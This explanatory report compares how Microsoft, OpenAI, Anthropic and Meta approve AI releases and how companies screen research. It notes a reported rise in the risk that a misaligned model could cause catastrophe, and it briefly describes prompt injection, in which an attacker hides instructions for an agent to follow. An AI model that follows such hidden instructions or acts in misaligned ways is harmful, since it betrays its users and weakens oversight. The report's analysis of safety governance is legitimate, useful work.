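The position is similar for generative AI releases. Experts issue requirements, but Microsoft doesn't say who signs off on a release or what happens when a team doesn't meet one. Its rules were more definite in 2022, under the second version of the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook. Microsoft told teams to "secure all required approvals" from the reviewers of their impact assessment, a document on whom a system might affect and how. Teams also had to update the assessment at least once a year, when they added a new intended use, and before each new stage of release. On paper, a reviewer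 could therefore delay a release by withholding a required approval. Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, and its summary of the new version doesn't make clear whether the approval rule remains.

The firmest promise to stop concerns the most capable models. Under Microsoft's frontier safety framework, a model with a high or critical risk in areas such as biological weapons or cyberattacks needs further review and safeguards before deployment. If the company finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it has committed itself to pausing both development and deployment. (Some of OpenAI's models also went before a Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI.)

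### How many cases are there?

Microsoft has published three of these transparency reports, but their numbers don't form a consistent series. The 2023 figure below comes from Maginative's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report*, a summary of the first report. The weekly rates are the reported figures divided by 52.

| Report | Period | Sensitive Uses cases | Generative AI release cases |
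|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2023 | Nearly 70% related to generative AI | – |
| 2025 | 2024 | 77% involved generative AI | More than 1,300 (25 a week) |
| 2026 | July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 (about 9 a week) | Nearly 2,500 (about 48 a week) |

The number of release cases nearly doubled between the last two reports, but this increase spans a year and a half because neither report covers the first half of 2025.

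Microsoft reports more than 1,900 Sensitive Uses submissions since 2019. Subtracting the latest 450 leaves about 1,450 up to June 2025, or four to five a week. The pace has since roughly doubled to about nine a week, close to the load of Google's Responsible Innovation team, which did about ten reviews a week with some 30 people. Microsoft gives its reviewers' professions but not their number, so it is unclear whether they have time for the "hands-on counseling" the company describes.

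Nearly 30% of the latest Sensitive Uses cases, or roughly 130, were custom systems for particular customers. About a fifth of those were in health care and life sciences and a tenth in financial services. The traffic-stop request would have counted as a custom system.

Microsoft's 2026 report is inconsistent about what it counts. It describes the 450 cases as "submitted" by teams in one part and "reviewed" by Microsoft in another. It also describes the 2,500 generative AI cases both as submissions and as releases that Microsoft "assessed". These descriptions agree only if reviewers finished every case they received and no team withdrew. Outsiders would especially want to know about withdrawals, because teams may abandon a project when they expect a refusal.

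Microsoft's figures for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are similarly inconsistent. Microsoft twice says that agents made up more than 30% of Sensitive Uses cases, or about 135, but its summary applies the 30% to generative AI releases, which would mean about 750. The smaller number is probably right, because the more detailed passage ties the figure to Sensitive Uses. It is also unclear whether a generative AI product that goes through Sensitive Uses review counts in both totals, so adding them together could count some products twice.

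The accounts of both programs don't include a breakdown by outcome. Microsoft doesn't report how many projects its reviewers blocked, held or approved with conditions.

### What did a review change?

Copilot Cowork is an agent that does office tasks, such as sending emails and arranging meetings, inside a company's Microsoft 365 account. Microsoft says it qualified for Sensitive Uses review "because of Cowork's agentic capabilities", though none of the three triggers mentions agents. The reviewers may have reasoned that an agent with access to someone's email could seriously harm people's work or privacy, or Microsoft may now routinely send agents to review.

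The reviewers worked with the AI Red Team to identify the main risks, including harmful content, mistakes, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for the agent to follow. The project team then built tests for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork has to get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. It can access only data that the user could already open, it flags suspected injection attempts, and it refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

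The exception for permission in the original request may turn out to be broad. For example, someone who tells Cowork to "sort out the meeting and let everyone know" has arguably approved every email it sends to do so.

Copilot Health lets people ask health questions and add their medical records and data from wearable devices. Working with the Office of Responsible AI, the project team identified two particular risks. Answers might not be based on credible sources, or they might fail to account for something relevant that the user hadn't mentioned. As an example of the second risk, Microsoft describes a user who asks about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, which could suggest a blood clot.

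For the first problem, the team used a published framework for judging the credibility of health sources and added Harvard Health answer cards on more than 500 common conditions and treatments. For the second, it designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions, with the user's consent. More than 250 clinicians, along with members of the public, evaluated the product. Microsoft released it to selected adult users in the United States in May 2026.

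These are real safeguards, but Microsoft doesn't separate the changes its reviewers demanded from those the project team would have made anyway. A competent team building a health chatbot would surely have thought about credible sources. Measuring what the review added would require the plan the team originally submitted, but Microsoft has published only the finished product.

Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report, is an older case and better evidence. In the 2025 report, Microsoft attributes its safeguards to "requirements issued by" the Sensitive Uses team. The feature is off by default, and a radiologist must review and sign off each draft before it can enter a patient's record. Reviewers had worried about drafts that didn't match the radiologist's findings, so the project team also measured such errors before each release. By the end of a public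 trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged. That could mean the drafts were good, or that busy doctors had stopped reading them closely, which is a known weakness of safeguards that rely on human checks.

### The rewritten Standard and the Emerging Technologies program

Reviewers work from the Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019. Microsoft published a revised version in 2022, added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and rewrote the whole document over the year to mid-2026. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part in the rewrite.

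The new Standard has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for other companies' applications that it deploys. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that the Standard combines core requirements, which always apply, with requirements for specific scenarios. The developer chapter sets core requirements for models, for platforms on which customers build, and for finished applications. For example, a companion chatbot would have to meet the core requirements for applications and a new Sensitive Interactions Policy, which covers systems that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. Under that policy, teams must use techniques to prevent the chatbot from behaving as if it were human, set boundaries against emotional entanglement, and add stronger protection for young people. If companion chatbots cause a new problem, Microsoft can change that policy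 without revising the rest of the Standard.

The deployer chapter contains the clearest rule for stopping a project in Microsoft's published material. Before deploying another company's application, a team checks whether the use is restricted or sensitive. Restricted uses "cannot proceed", while sensitive ones go to review. For other risks, the team records what remains after its safeguards, "along with the rationale for proceeding", which seems to imply that the team will proceed.

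The Emerging Technologies program examines new capabilities, which often have no rules yet, such as long-term memory and agents that operate a computer as a person would. It issues what Microsoft calls "early steer" guidance, some of which may later become a requirement in the Standard. Microsoft dates the program to 2025, but its reviewers had already drafted guidance on audio, image editing and agents in 2024.

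The program draws on Sensitive Uses cases, among other sources, so one difficult review can change the rules for every team. Memory may be an example. The program studied it, and Microsoft's web page *Principles and approach* lists the memory feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot among the products that went through Sensitive Uses review.

### Human rights review before a contract

Sensitive Uses review applies to AI, but customers can also do serious harm with ordinary cloud storage. Microsoft's hardest recent case involved both AI and cloud storage.

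On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft opened a review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling. In late September, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense. Covington had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, including evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

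Microsoft then announced changes to its human rights controls for work with national security agencies (Davies and Abraham, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, 4 June 2026). In its own statement, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft makes a modest promise to "enhance existing pre-contract review processes for national security-related engagements", so it was already reviewing such deals before signing them. A team had examined the existing process and was working on ways to apply it efficiently while making the human rights checks more effective.

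The statement leaves out who carries out the pre-contract review, which contracts qualify and who can refuse one. It also doesn't mention Sensitive Uses review, so it is unclear whether a defence ministry that wanted facial recognition would face two reviews or a single combined one. Microsoft has disclosed that in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it approved some of Israel's requests for emergency help finding hostages and denied others.

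A July 2026 shareholder proposal, published by the Catholic advocacy group IPJC (2026), objects that the *Guardian*, rather than Microsoft's own human rights checks, discovered the misuse. The criticism is fair, but a stricter review before signing would only partly address it, because a storage contract can look ordinary at signing. Afterwards, Microsoft can see how much storage a customer uses and where, but it treats the contents as private. Neither Microsoft nor Covington looked at the ministry's data during the investigation.

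Some of the other measures in Microsoft's statement address this later period. The company plans to periodically review its policies on acceptable use and national security, including how they apply when the scope of the work changes or events intervene. It is re-examining what should trigger extra human rights checks. It has also opened a reporting channel, "Trusted Technology Review", that lets any employee raise concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how Microsoft develops or deploys its technology. An engineer who works with a customer every week may notice a new use long before a reviewer has reason to reopen the contract.

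## How do OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta approve releases?

OpenAI and Anthropic are more specific than Google or Microsoft about who makes the final decision on a new model. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, decides on the advice of an internal committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated official decide together. Meta also reviews its strongest models, but most of its reviews concern ordinary product launches, and a settlement with the US government requires many of these reviews.

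Outsiders know how OpenAI and Anthropic approve releases mainly from the companies' own policies, which set out who should make each decision but seldom record who actually made it. The most useful evidence on Meta is internal documents that NPR and Reuters obtained.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI published a beta version of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and a full revision in April 2025. The revision covers the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model has "High" capability if it could make an existing route to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" capability if it could create a new one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

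OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The framework gives no formula for what counts as sufficient, so someone has to judge whether the safeguards are enough.

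Staff prepare two reports for that judgement: a Capabilities Report on what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report on the protections and the evidence that they work. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from across the company, reads both. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Group then assesses the remaining risk and "makes recommendations to OpenAI Leadership on whether it's safe enough to deploy".

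For these decisions, OpenAI defines "leadership" as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, so one person can accept or reject the Group's advice. AI News, in an article on the 2025 revision, wrote that leadership keeps the final decision but "is expected to act on" the Group's guidance, which is weaker than a rule requiring it to do so. The beta version was more direct. It let leadership decide without the Group's participation, so the Group could not delay a launch by failing to reach a view.

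The advice still has some influence, because a chief executive who launched a model against a written recommendation would have to defend that choice to the board, and to the public if the recommendation leaked.

It has become less clear who prepares the evidence. The beta version gave the technical work to a dedicated Preparedness team, which ran evaluations and reported regularly to the Group. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). This matters because the Group's members have other jobs and depend on full-time specialists to tell them what a model can do. If those specialists now work for the teams that build the models, the Group may be getting its evidence from the people it is supposed to check.

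OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It has promised to first confirm that the risks have changed, to publicly admit any adjustment, and to keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. Google's reviewers may weigh competitors' models in a similar way, but the practice is easier to spot at OpenAI because it has promised to disclose it.

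### How Astra went through the framework

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. In August 2026 the company warned that the model might reach that level for cybersecurity, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September after further tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

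Under the framework, the results of such tests go into the Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group considers whether the model has crossed the threshold. A model rated Critical needs strong safeguards even during development, and these can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. So although the group can only advise on a release, its rating may still raise a project team's costs if the chief executive accepts it.

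OpenAI presented the stronger safeguards as the way to a release, so the Critical rating led in effect to approval with conditions, not a block. The company announced the rating with the words "We now believe", which could refer to the Group's view, the chief executive's or both. Outsiders can't tell from that wording whether anyone disagreed.

OpenAI assessed Astra under its existing Preparedness Framework, but Constantin reported in August that the company was already rewriting the framework because the model had come so close to the Critical threshold. This makes some sense, since the rules for Critical models had never been applied to a real one, but it also means OpenAI was revising its rules for the most dangerous models just as it had one to release. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices correspond to new legal requirements in California and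 the European Union, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its decisions.

### The board committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that sits above the chief executive. OpenAI set it up in May 2024, two weeks after launching GPT-4o, whose safety tests were reportedly rushed. That September, OpenAI made it an oversight committee of board members, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Executives brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can review the executives' decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

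The committee's power became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its restructuring. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general published, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice but not an order from this committee.

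However, a release does not have to wait for the committee's approval, so it goes ahead if the members are busy or trust the briefing they get. By contrast, a study cannot begin until an institutional review board approves it. To stop a launch, OpenAI's committee must notice a problem, decide that it is serious and act in time, and it relies on executives for much of what it knows. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any release that the committee stopped. The committee may have found nothing serious, or executives may have fixed problems once they knew it was watching.

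### Who decides under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy?

Anthropic's frontier safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It is the fifth version since February, when the company rewrote the policy completely.

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy changed the question that reviewers have to answer. The company had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt by itself from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. The company argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace,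 and the world may end up less safe.

That argument has some force, but the new policy gives an internal reviewer weaker grounds for objecting. Under the old policy, a reviewer could object that a required safeguard was missing. Now Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and a project team with a useful model can always cite benefits. Google's 2025 rewrite of its AI Principles had a similar effect.

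The main document in Anthropic's process is the Risk Report. The company's experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then look for weak reasoning and gaps in the evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

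Anthropic has no standing committee that makes a recommendation along the way, unlike OpenAI, which has its Safety Advisory Group. Colleagues comment on the report but don't vote on it. Anthropic also had its model comment on the *Risk Report* of August 2026, whose table of contents lists a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model may well catch errors that colleagues miss, but it is an odd choice to review a chapter on whether models like it are trustworthy.

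Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models that were publicly available on a certain date rather than a single release. If a new model comes out between reports and is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish a separate analysis of it. Otherwise, the system card that comes with each new model is enough.

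The officer therefore does most of the project-level review. Under the policy, the officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions" and checks that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy when its meaning is unclear. This gives one employee a lot of power and carries the risk of conflicts of interest that Hadley and colleagues' interviewees saw in single-officer reviews.

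The report goes to both the chief executive and the officer for "final review and approval", which suggests that either can refuse. But Anthropic has no stated procedure for a disagreement, so it is unclear whether the officer can veto the chief executive's decision or only argue against it.

### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

A board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust sit above Anthropic's executives. The Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in the company, and it can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic created it so that people other than investors would have a say in how the company balances profit against its public mission.

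In most cases the chief executive and the officer approve a Risk Report without needing approval from the board or the Trust. They then promptly send both bodies their decision, the report and the internal feedback. Including the feedback is useful because, if several experts called the evidence weak and the executives went ahead anyway, the directors could read the objections. They would read them only after the decision, though, and the policy gives them no specific power to reverse it. The board could presumably still overrule or dismiss the chief executive, as any board can.

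The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. The company might conclude that AI models in general, including its own, pose a high risk of catastrophe, but that releasing one more would add little because competitors have similar models. If that reasoning plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report, and their refusal would be binding. At Google, a team can rely on the same reasoning, and no published rule sends the case to the directors.

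The comparison with competitors triggers a requirement for approval from above only when it is a "major" part of the justification. When it plays a smaller part, the policy requires extra written analysis but no approval. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a stricter rule in the February version, which required approval even for a decision "partly based" on marginal risk. Under the current rule, an executive who wants to avoid a vote has a reason to describe the comparison as a supporting point, and the policy doesn't name anyone else to decide how large a role it played.

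Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic lists the changes on its website). Otherwise, outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. The executives have therefore usually decided before the reviewers start reading. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust see the report.

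A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research seems to have doubled the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets either condition. Mowshowitz (2026) criticises this arrangement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, arguing that Anthropic gathers a lot of data but that its final judgements are "a function of vibes". He also disputes the company's decision that its newest model falls below the research threshold. He cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times and possibly as much as three.

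That estimate is close to two, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Anthropic's definition concerns the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and the company warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double that rate. Mowshowitz also thinks that most of the company's threshold decisions turn out well. He argues more persuasively that nobody outside the company knows in advance what result would make it conclude that a model had crossed the threshold. The people who would face extra scrutiny if a model crossed a threshold should not be the only ones to interpret that threshold.

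### One model, two kinds of access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, on 9 November 2026. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Reviewers therefore had to judge whether the model was safe with each combination of safeguards and users, and the answer differed between the two.

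If a Fable user asks for help attacking a piece of network software, automatic filters may flag the question. In most of Anthropic's applications, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers it. Flagged questions about biology go to Claude Opus 5. A hospital's security team whose questions are repeatedly flagged can apply to a verification programme for fuller access, as can life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

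In project-level review terms, Fable's safeguards are a condition of its general release, and user vetting is a condition of access to Mythos. These conditions inconvenience harmless users. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, warned that the filters would block some benign requests because the company had chosen a wide safety margin for the model's improved cyber skills.

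The evidence on biology shows how much judgement such a decision requires. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic placed version 5.1 between the two, "with some uncertainty". It reached the same conclusion about 5.2 after an exercise in which participants spent up to 16 hours on a difficult problem with the model's help. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in that time without Mythos, but graders gave none of the resulting reports more than three out of ten for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who describes these results, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but wants to know what score would have changed it.

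A worse risk rating does not automatically delay a release. For version 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low" because of recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests, but still released the model. That increase may be a poor reason to stop a launch, but the company's policy sets no rating at which it must stop one.

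Under the policy, Anthropic's experts prepare the evidence for this release, and the chief executive and the officer make the decision. It is less clear which rule led to the split between Fable and Mythos. The biology filters clearly follow from the policy, which requires such filters and allows exemptions for trusted users. But none of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, so the cyber restrictions probably come from elsewhere, perhaps from the separate compliance framework Anthropic uses for legal requirements.

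Three weeks later the chief executive, Dario Amodei, went beyond what the policy required by pausing the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He announced a six-week delay that he might extend (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

### Meta's reviews and the Federal Trade Commission

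Meta's launch reviews predate the current wave of AI, and many are legally required, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's release processes when those companies designed them. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their control over personal data. Under the settlement, the company must carry out a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and document its decisions. It must also give its chief executive and an independent assessor a quarterly report on these reviews, and show the report to the FTC on request.

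Meta says a team of specialists in areas such as privacy, law and policy examines each project and decides what has to change before launch. If the specialists can't agree on the risks or the remedy, they must escalate the case to senior leaders and, if necessary, to the chief executive. This design is fairly strong on paper because review doesn't depend on a team's willingness to ask for it, unlike Google's 2022 process, in which a team "can request" a review. The settlement covers only privacy, though, and Meta was not under the same legal obligation when it built its reviews for other risks, such as harm to young people or the spread of false information.

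Meta uses a different process for its most capable models, set out in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Research and product teams assess the risks that remain after safeguards, with help from other reviewers as needed. As at OpenAI and Anthropic, senior executives then decide whether to ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta has promised to stop developing a model if it could uniquely enable a catastrophe that the company can't prevent with safeguards.

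### Automating up to 90% of risk assessments

NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers generally had to approve a feature before a team could launch it on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. Under the new process, the team would complete a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements. A person would no longer review each project by default, but would do so if the project raised new risks or the team asked for more advice.

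Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it audited those decisions, and that it would still use human expertise for "novel and complex issues". However, NPR's documents showed the company considering automation in areas that don't sound low-risk, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both accounts may be true, since a small change to a product for teenagers can be routine. In that case, the review depends on how well the system separates routine changes from serious ones, which it does using answers from the people who want to launch.

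Microsoft also uses a questionnaire to sort its generative AI products, but experts still review the team's plans before release. Meta's change goes further because no expert would review the plans for most projects. There is a reasonable case for this, because a company that updates its products thousands of times a year can't give each update a thoughtful human review, and reviewers who approve trivial updates all day probably pay less attention to a dangerous one. But teams used to need reviewers' approval to launch, and under the new process a team that describes its work as routine can launch without it.

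In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was also cutting staff in its risk organisation, and that Michel Protti, the executive in charge of privacy compliance for its products, had told employees that the company was moving from individual manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process. The cuts make the change hard to reverse, because Meta would have fewer experienced people to put back on reviews if the audits showed that the system was missing serious risks.

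### The chatbot rules that reviewers approved

A review can fail even when people carry it out and can refuse approval. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which told staff and contractors what chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. It permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. It also permitted chatbots to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false information about public figures as long as the text admitted it was untrue.

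According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved these rules, as had its chief ethicist, so the rules had not bypassed review.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. He also acknowledged the company had not enforced its rules consistently. Later that month, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers.

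The company did not explain how so many reviewers approved the passages. Perhaps nobody read all 200 pages closely, and each department assumed that another had checked the examples about children. Or the reviewers may have read the examples and accepted them as the limit of what the chatbots were allowed to do, rather than as what they should do. If nobody read closely, a shorter document and a named person responsible for each chapter might have helped. If the reviewers knew what they were approving, the fault lay in their judgement, and a stronger veto would not have helped because none of them wanted to use it.

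### Advice to an executive, and a refusal that binds

Suppose reviewers conclude that a new model gives too much help with cyberattacks, but the chief executive wants to launch it within days. If the reviewers are an advisory committee, they have to persuade the chief executive before the launch. If they fail, the model is released, and they have at most put their objection on record. If their refusal is binding, the model stays unreleased until they change their minds, the project team fixes the problem, or a body with the authority to overrule them does so.

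OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power than the company's Safety and Security Committee, which can block a launch. But the committee has to step in to do so, because launches don't require its consent. Anthropic's board and Trust have the strongest power of any of these bodies when marginal risk plays a major role, because executives can't proceed until both approve, but they have no vote in ordinary cases.

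| Decision | Who prepares the evidence | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: frontier model | Staff who write the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee; the board |
| Anthropic: ordinary case | Internal experts | No standing committee; colleagues and usually outsiders comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named in the policy; board and Trust learn afterwards |
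| Anthropic: marginal risk plays a major role | Internal experts | As above | Chief executive, officer, board and Trust | Either the board or the Trust, by withholding approval |
| Meta: frontier model (2025 framework) | Research and product teams | Other reviewers, as needed | A leadership team | Not stated |
| Meta: product launch with human review | Project team | Specialist reviewers | The reviewers, if they agree | Senior leaders, then the chief executive, if they don't |
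| Meta: automated product review | Project team, by questionnaire | None | The automated system sets requirements; the team confirms it has met them | Human reviewers, if the case reaches them |

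## How do companies screen research before it is done or published?

Much of the research inside an AI company never leads to a product, so launch reviewers don't see it. Companies screen research in three ways. An ethics review of a study on people covers how the researchers will treat participants. A review of effects on society covers what other people might do with the results. Publication clearance determines whether outsiders may read the paper. For example, a company could treat its volunteers well in a study of how often people believe a chatbot's mistakes, see no danger in the findings, and still refuse to publish them because they are about its own chatbot.

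### Studies on people

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread online. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported that people who saw fewer of their friends' positive posts went on to use fewer positive words and more negative ones, while people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The differences were tiny, at most about one word in a thousand.

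Kramer and colleagues did not ask these users for permission. They counted the users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent, although the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Two of the three researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, but Cornell's IRB decided it had nothing to review because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. The Common Rule did not apply to Facebook either, so no IRB considered whether it was acceptable to try to make people sadder without telling them. After a public outcry, the journal printed an expression of concern about the lack of consent.

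The same gap can arise whenever a company deals with a study's participants and a university analyzes the data. *IRB Collaborations With Tech Companies Could Mean What to the IRB?* (2017), an article for people who work with IRBs, recommended caution because of the Facebook case. In it, Elizabeth Buchanan, an ethicist at the University of Wisconsin-Stout, said that ties between academic researchers and industry were growing.

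In October 2014 Facebook announced closer review for studies of sensitive subjects, such as emotions, and of particular groups of people. *Evolving the IRB*, a 2016 paper by Facebook employees Jackman and Kanerva, describes the process. It argues that existing ethical guidelines don't always fit the problems that industry researchers face, and that companies should develop rules suited to their own work. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, presented the paper as the first disclosure of Facebook's internal process (*W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*).

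Under that process, a research manager reviewed each proposal first and passed the more sensitive ones to a standing group of employees, including experts in law and ethics. The group considered the value of the research, the possible harm, the protection of users' data, and whether the study was consistent with users' expectations. The last test would probably have caught the emotion experiment, since few people in 2012 expected Facebook to adjust their feeds to see if their mood changed. But this test protects users less than consent does, because employees decide what users expect without having to ask them.

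Facebook's review resembled an institutional review board (IRB) but did not follow the rules for one. The company did not have to include an outside reviewer, keep minutes for federal inspectors or accept a refusal as final.

Critics of the Facebook experiment may have focused on the wrong problem. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer points out that people object when a company tests a change on some of its users but not when it imposes the same change on everyone untested. Facebook's ordinary feed also affected people's moods, and no ethics board had approved it. If Meyer is right, reviewing only experiments gives companies a reason to stop experimenting, or at least to stop publishing, while their products go on affecting people just as much. The sensible response is to review product changes as well as studies.

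Microsoft Research's board is closer to a real IRB. In *Disrupting IRB*, a talk about how the laboratory created its ethics framework and submission system, Tsai (2015) noted that industry laboratories may have no ethics process. Microsoft designed its system for people who do research on the web. The laboratory has also registered its board with HHS as an IRB, and its researchers cite the registration in their papers. Registration doesn't certify the board's quality or make federal law apply to research that Microsoft funds, so Microsoft follows the IRB model for that research by choice.

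Google DeepMind's equivalent is its Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, which is separate from the committees that judge whole projects. DeepMind's papers on experiments with volunteers typically report that the committee gave a "favourable opinion", the phrase that British research ethics committees use. British law requires an ethics committee to approve drug trials and some other medical research, but generally not studies that pay volunteers to play a game online. DeepMind's committee, like Facebook's, resembles the committees that the law requires but is not itself legally required.

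Many journals and conferences expect researchers to report an ethics approval, which puts some pressure on companies to review studies where the law doesn't. That pressure disappears if the company never intends to publish. These reviews protect both participants and the company when a study that upsets people is also likely to make headlines. If a study will stay secret, the company has much less to fear from it, even though participants face much the same risk.

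### How reviewers shaped the release of AlphaFold

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which biologists previously had to work out through slow and expensive experiments. The worry was that someone might use the predictions to cause harm, not that the research would harm volunteers, because it had none. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's own account, is one of the few descriptions by any AI company of a research review from the questions asked to the result.

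DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, the forerunner of the RSC, met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations, and could suggest changing or slowing work. As DeepMind prepared AlphaFold for a 2020 international contest in predicting protein structures, staff realised that it might solve the problem and that they lacked the expertise to judge the consequences. They consulted more than 30 outside specialists in fields such as biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights.

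DeepMind's discussions with specialists began with the danger of accidents or deliberate misuse. The specialists persuaded DeepMind that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, because an attacker would still face many practical barriers. Many also argued that free and widespread access would bring the greatest benefit. The advice did not cover later systems, which DeepMind accepted it would have to evaluate separately.

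The clearest change concerned predictions to which AlphaFold gave low confidence scores. DeepMind had considered leaving these out, but outside experts explained why biologists needed them and advised on how to present them. DeepMind released them with prominent labels, so that biologists could see which parts of a structure to trust and which to check by experiment. This shows what outsiders can add to a review, since a committee worried only about mistakes would probably have removed the predictions and made the database less useful.

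The specialists also warned that a free tool might mainly help scientists who already had money. DeepMind then partnered with groups that work on neglected problems, including the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which studies Chagas disease and leishmaniasis.

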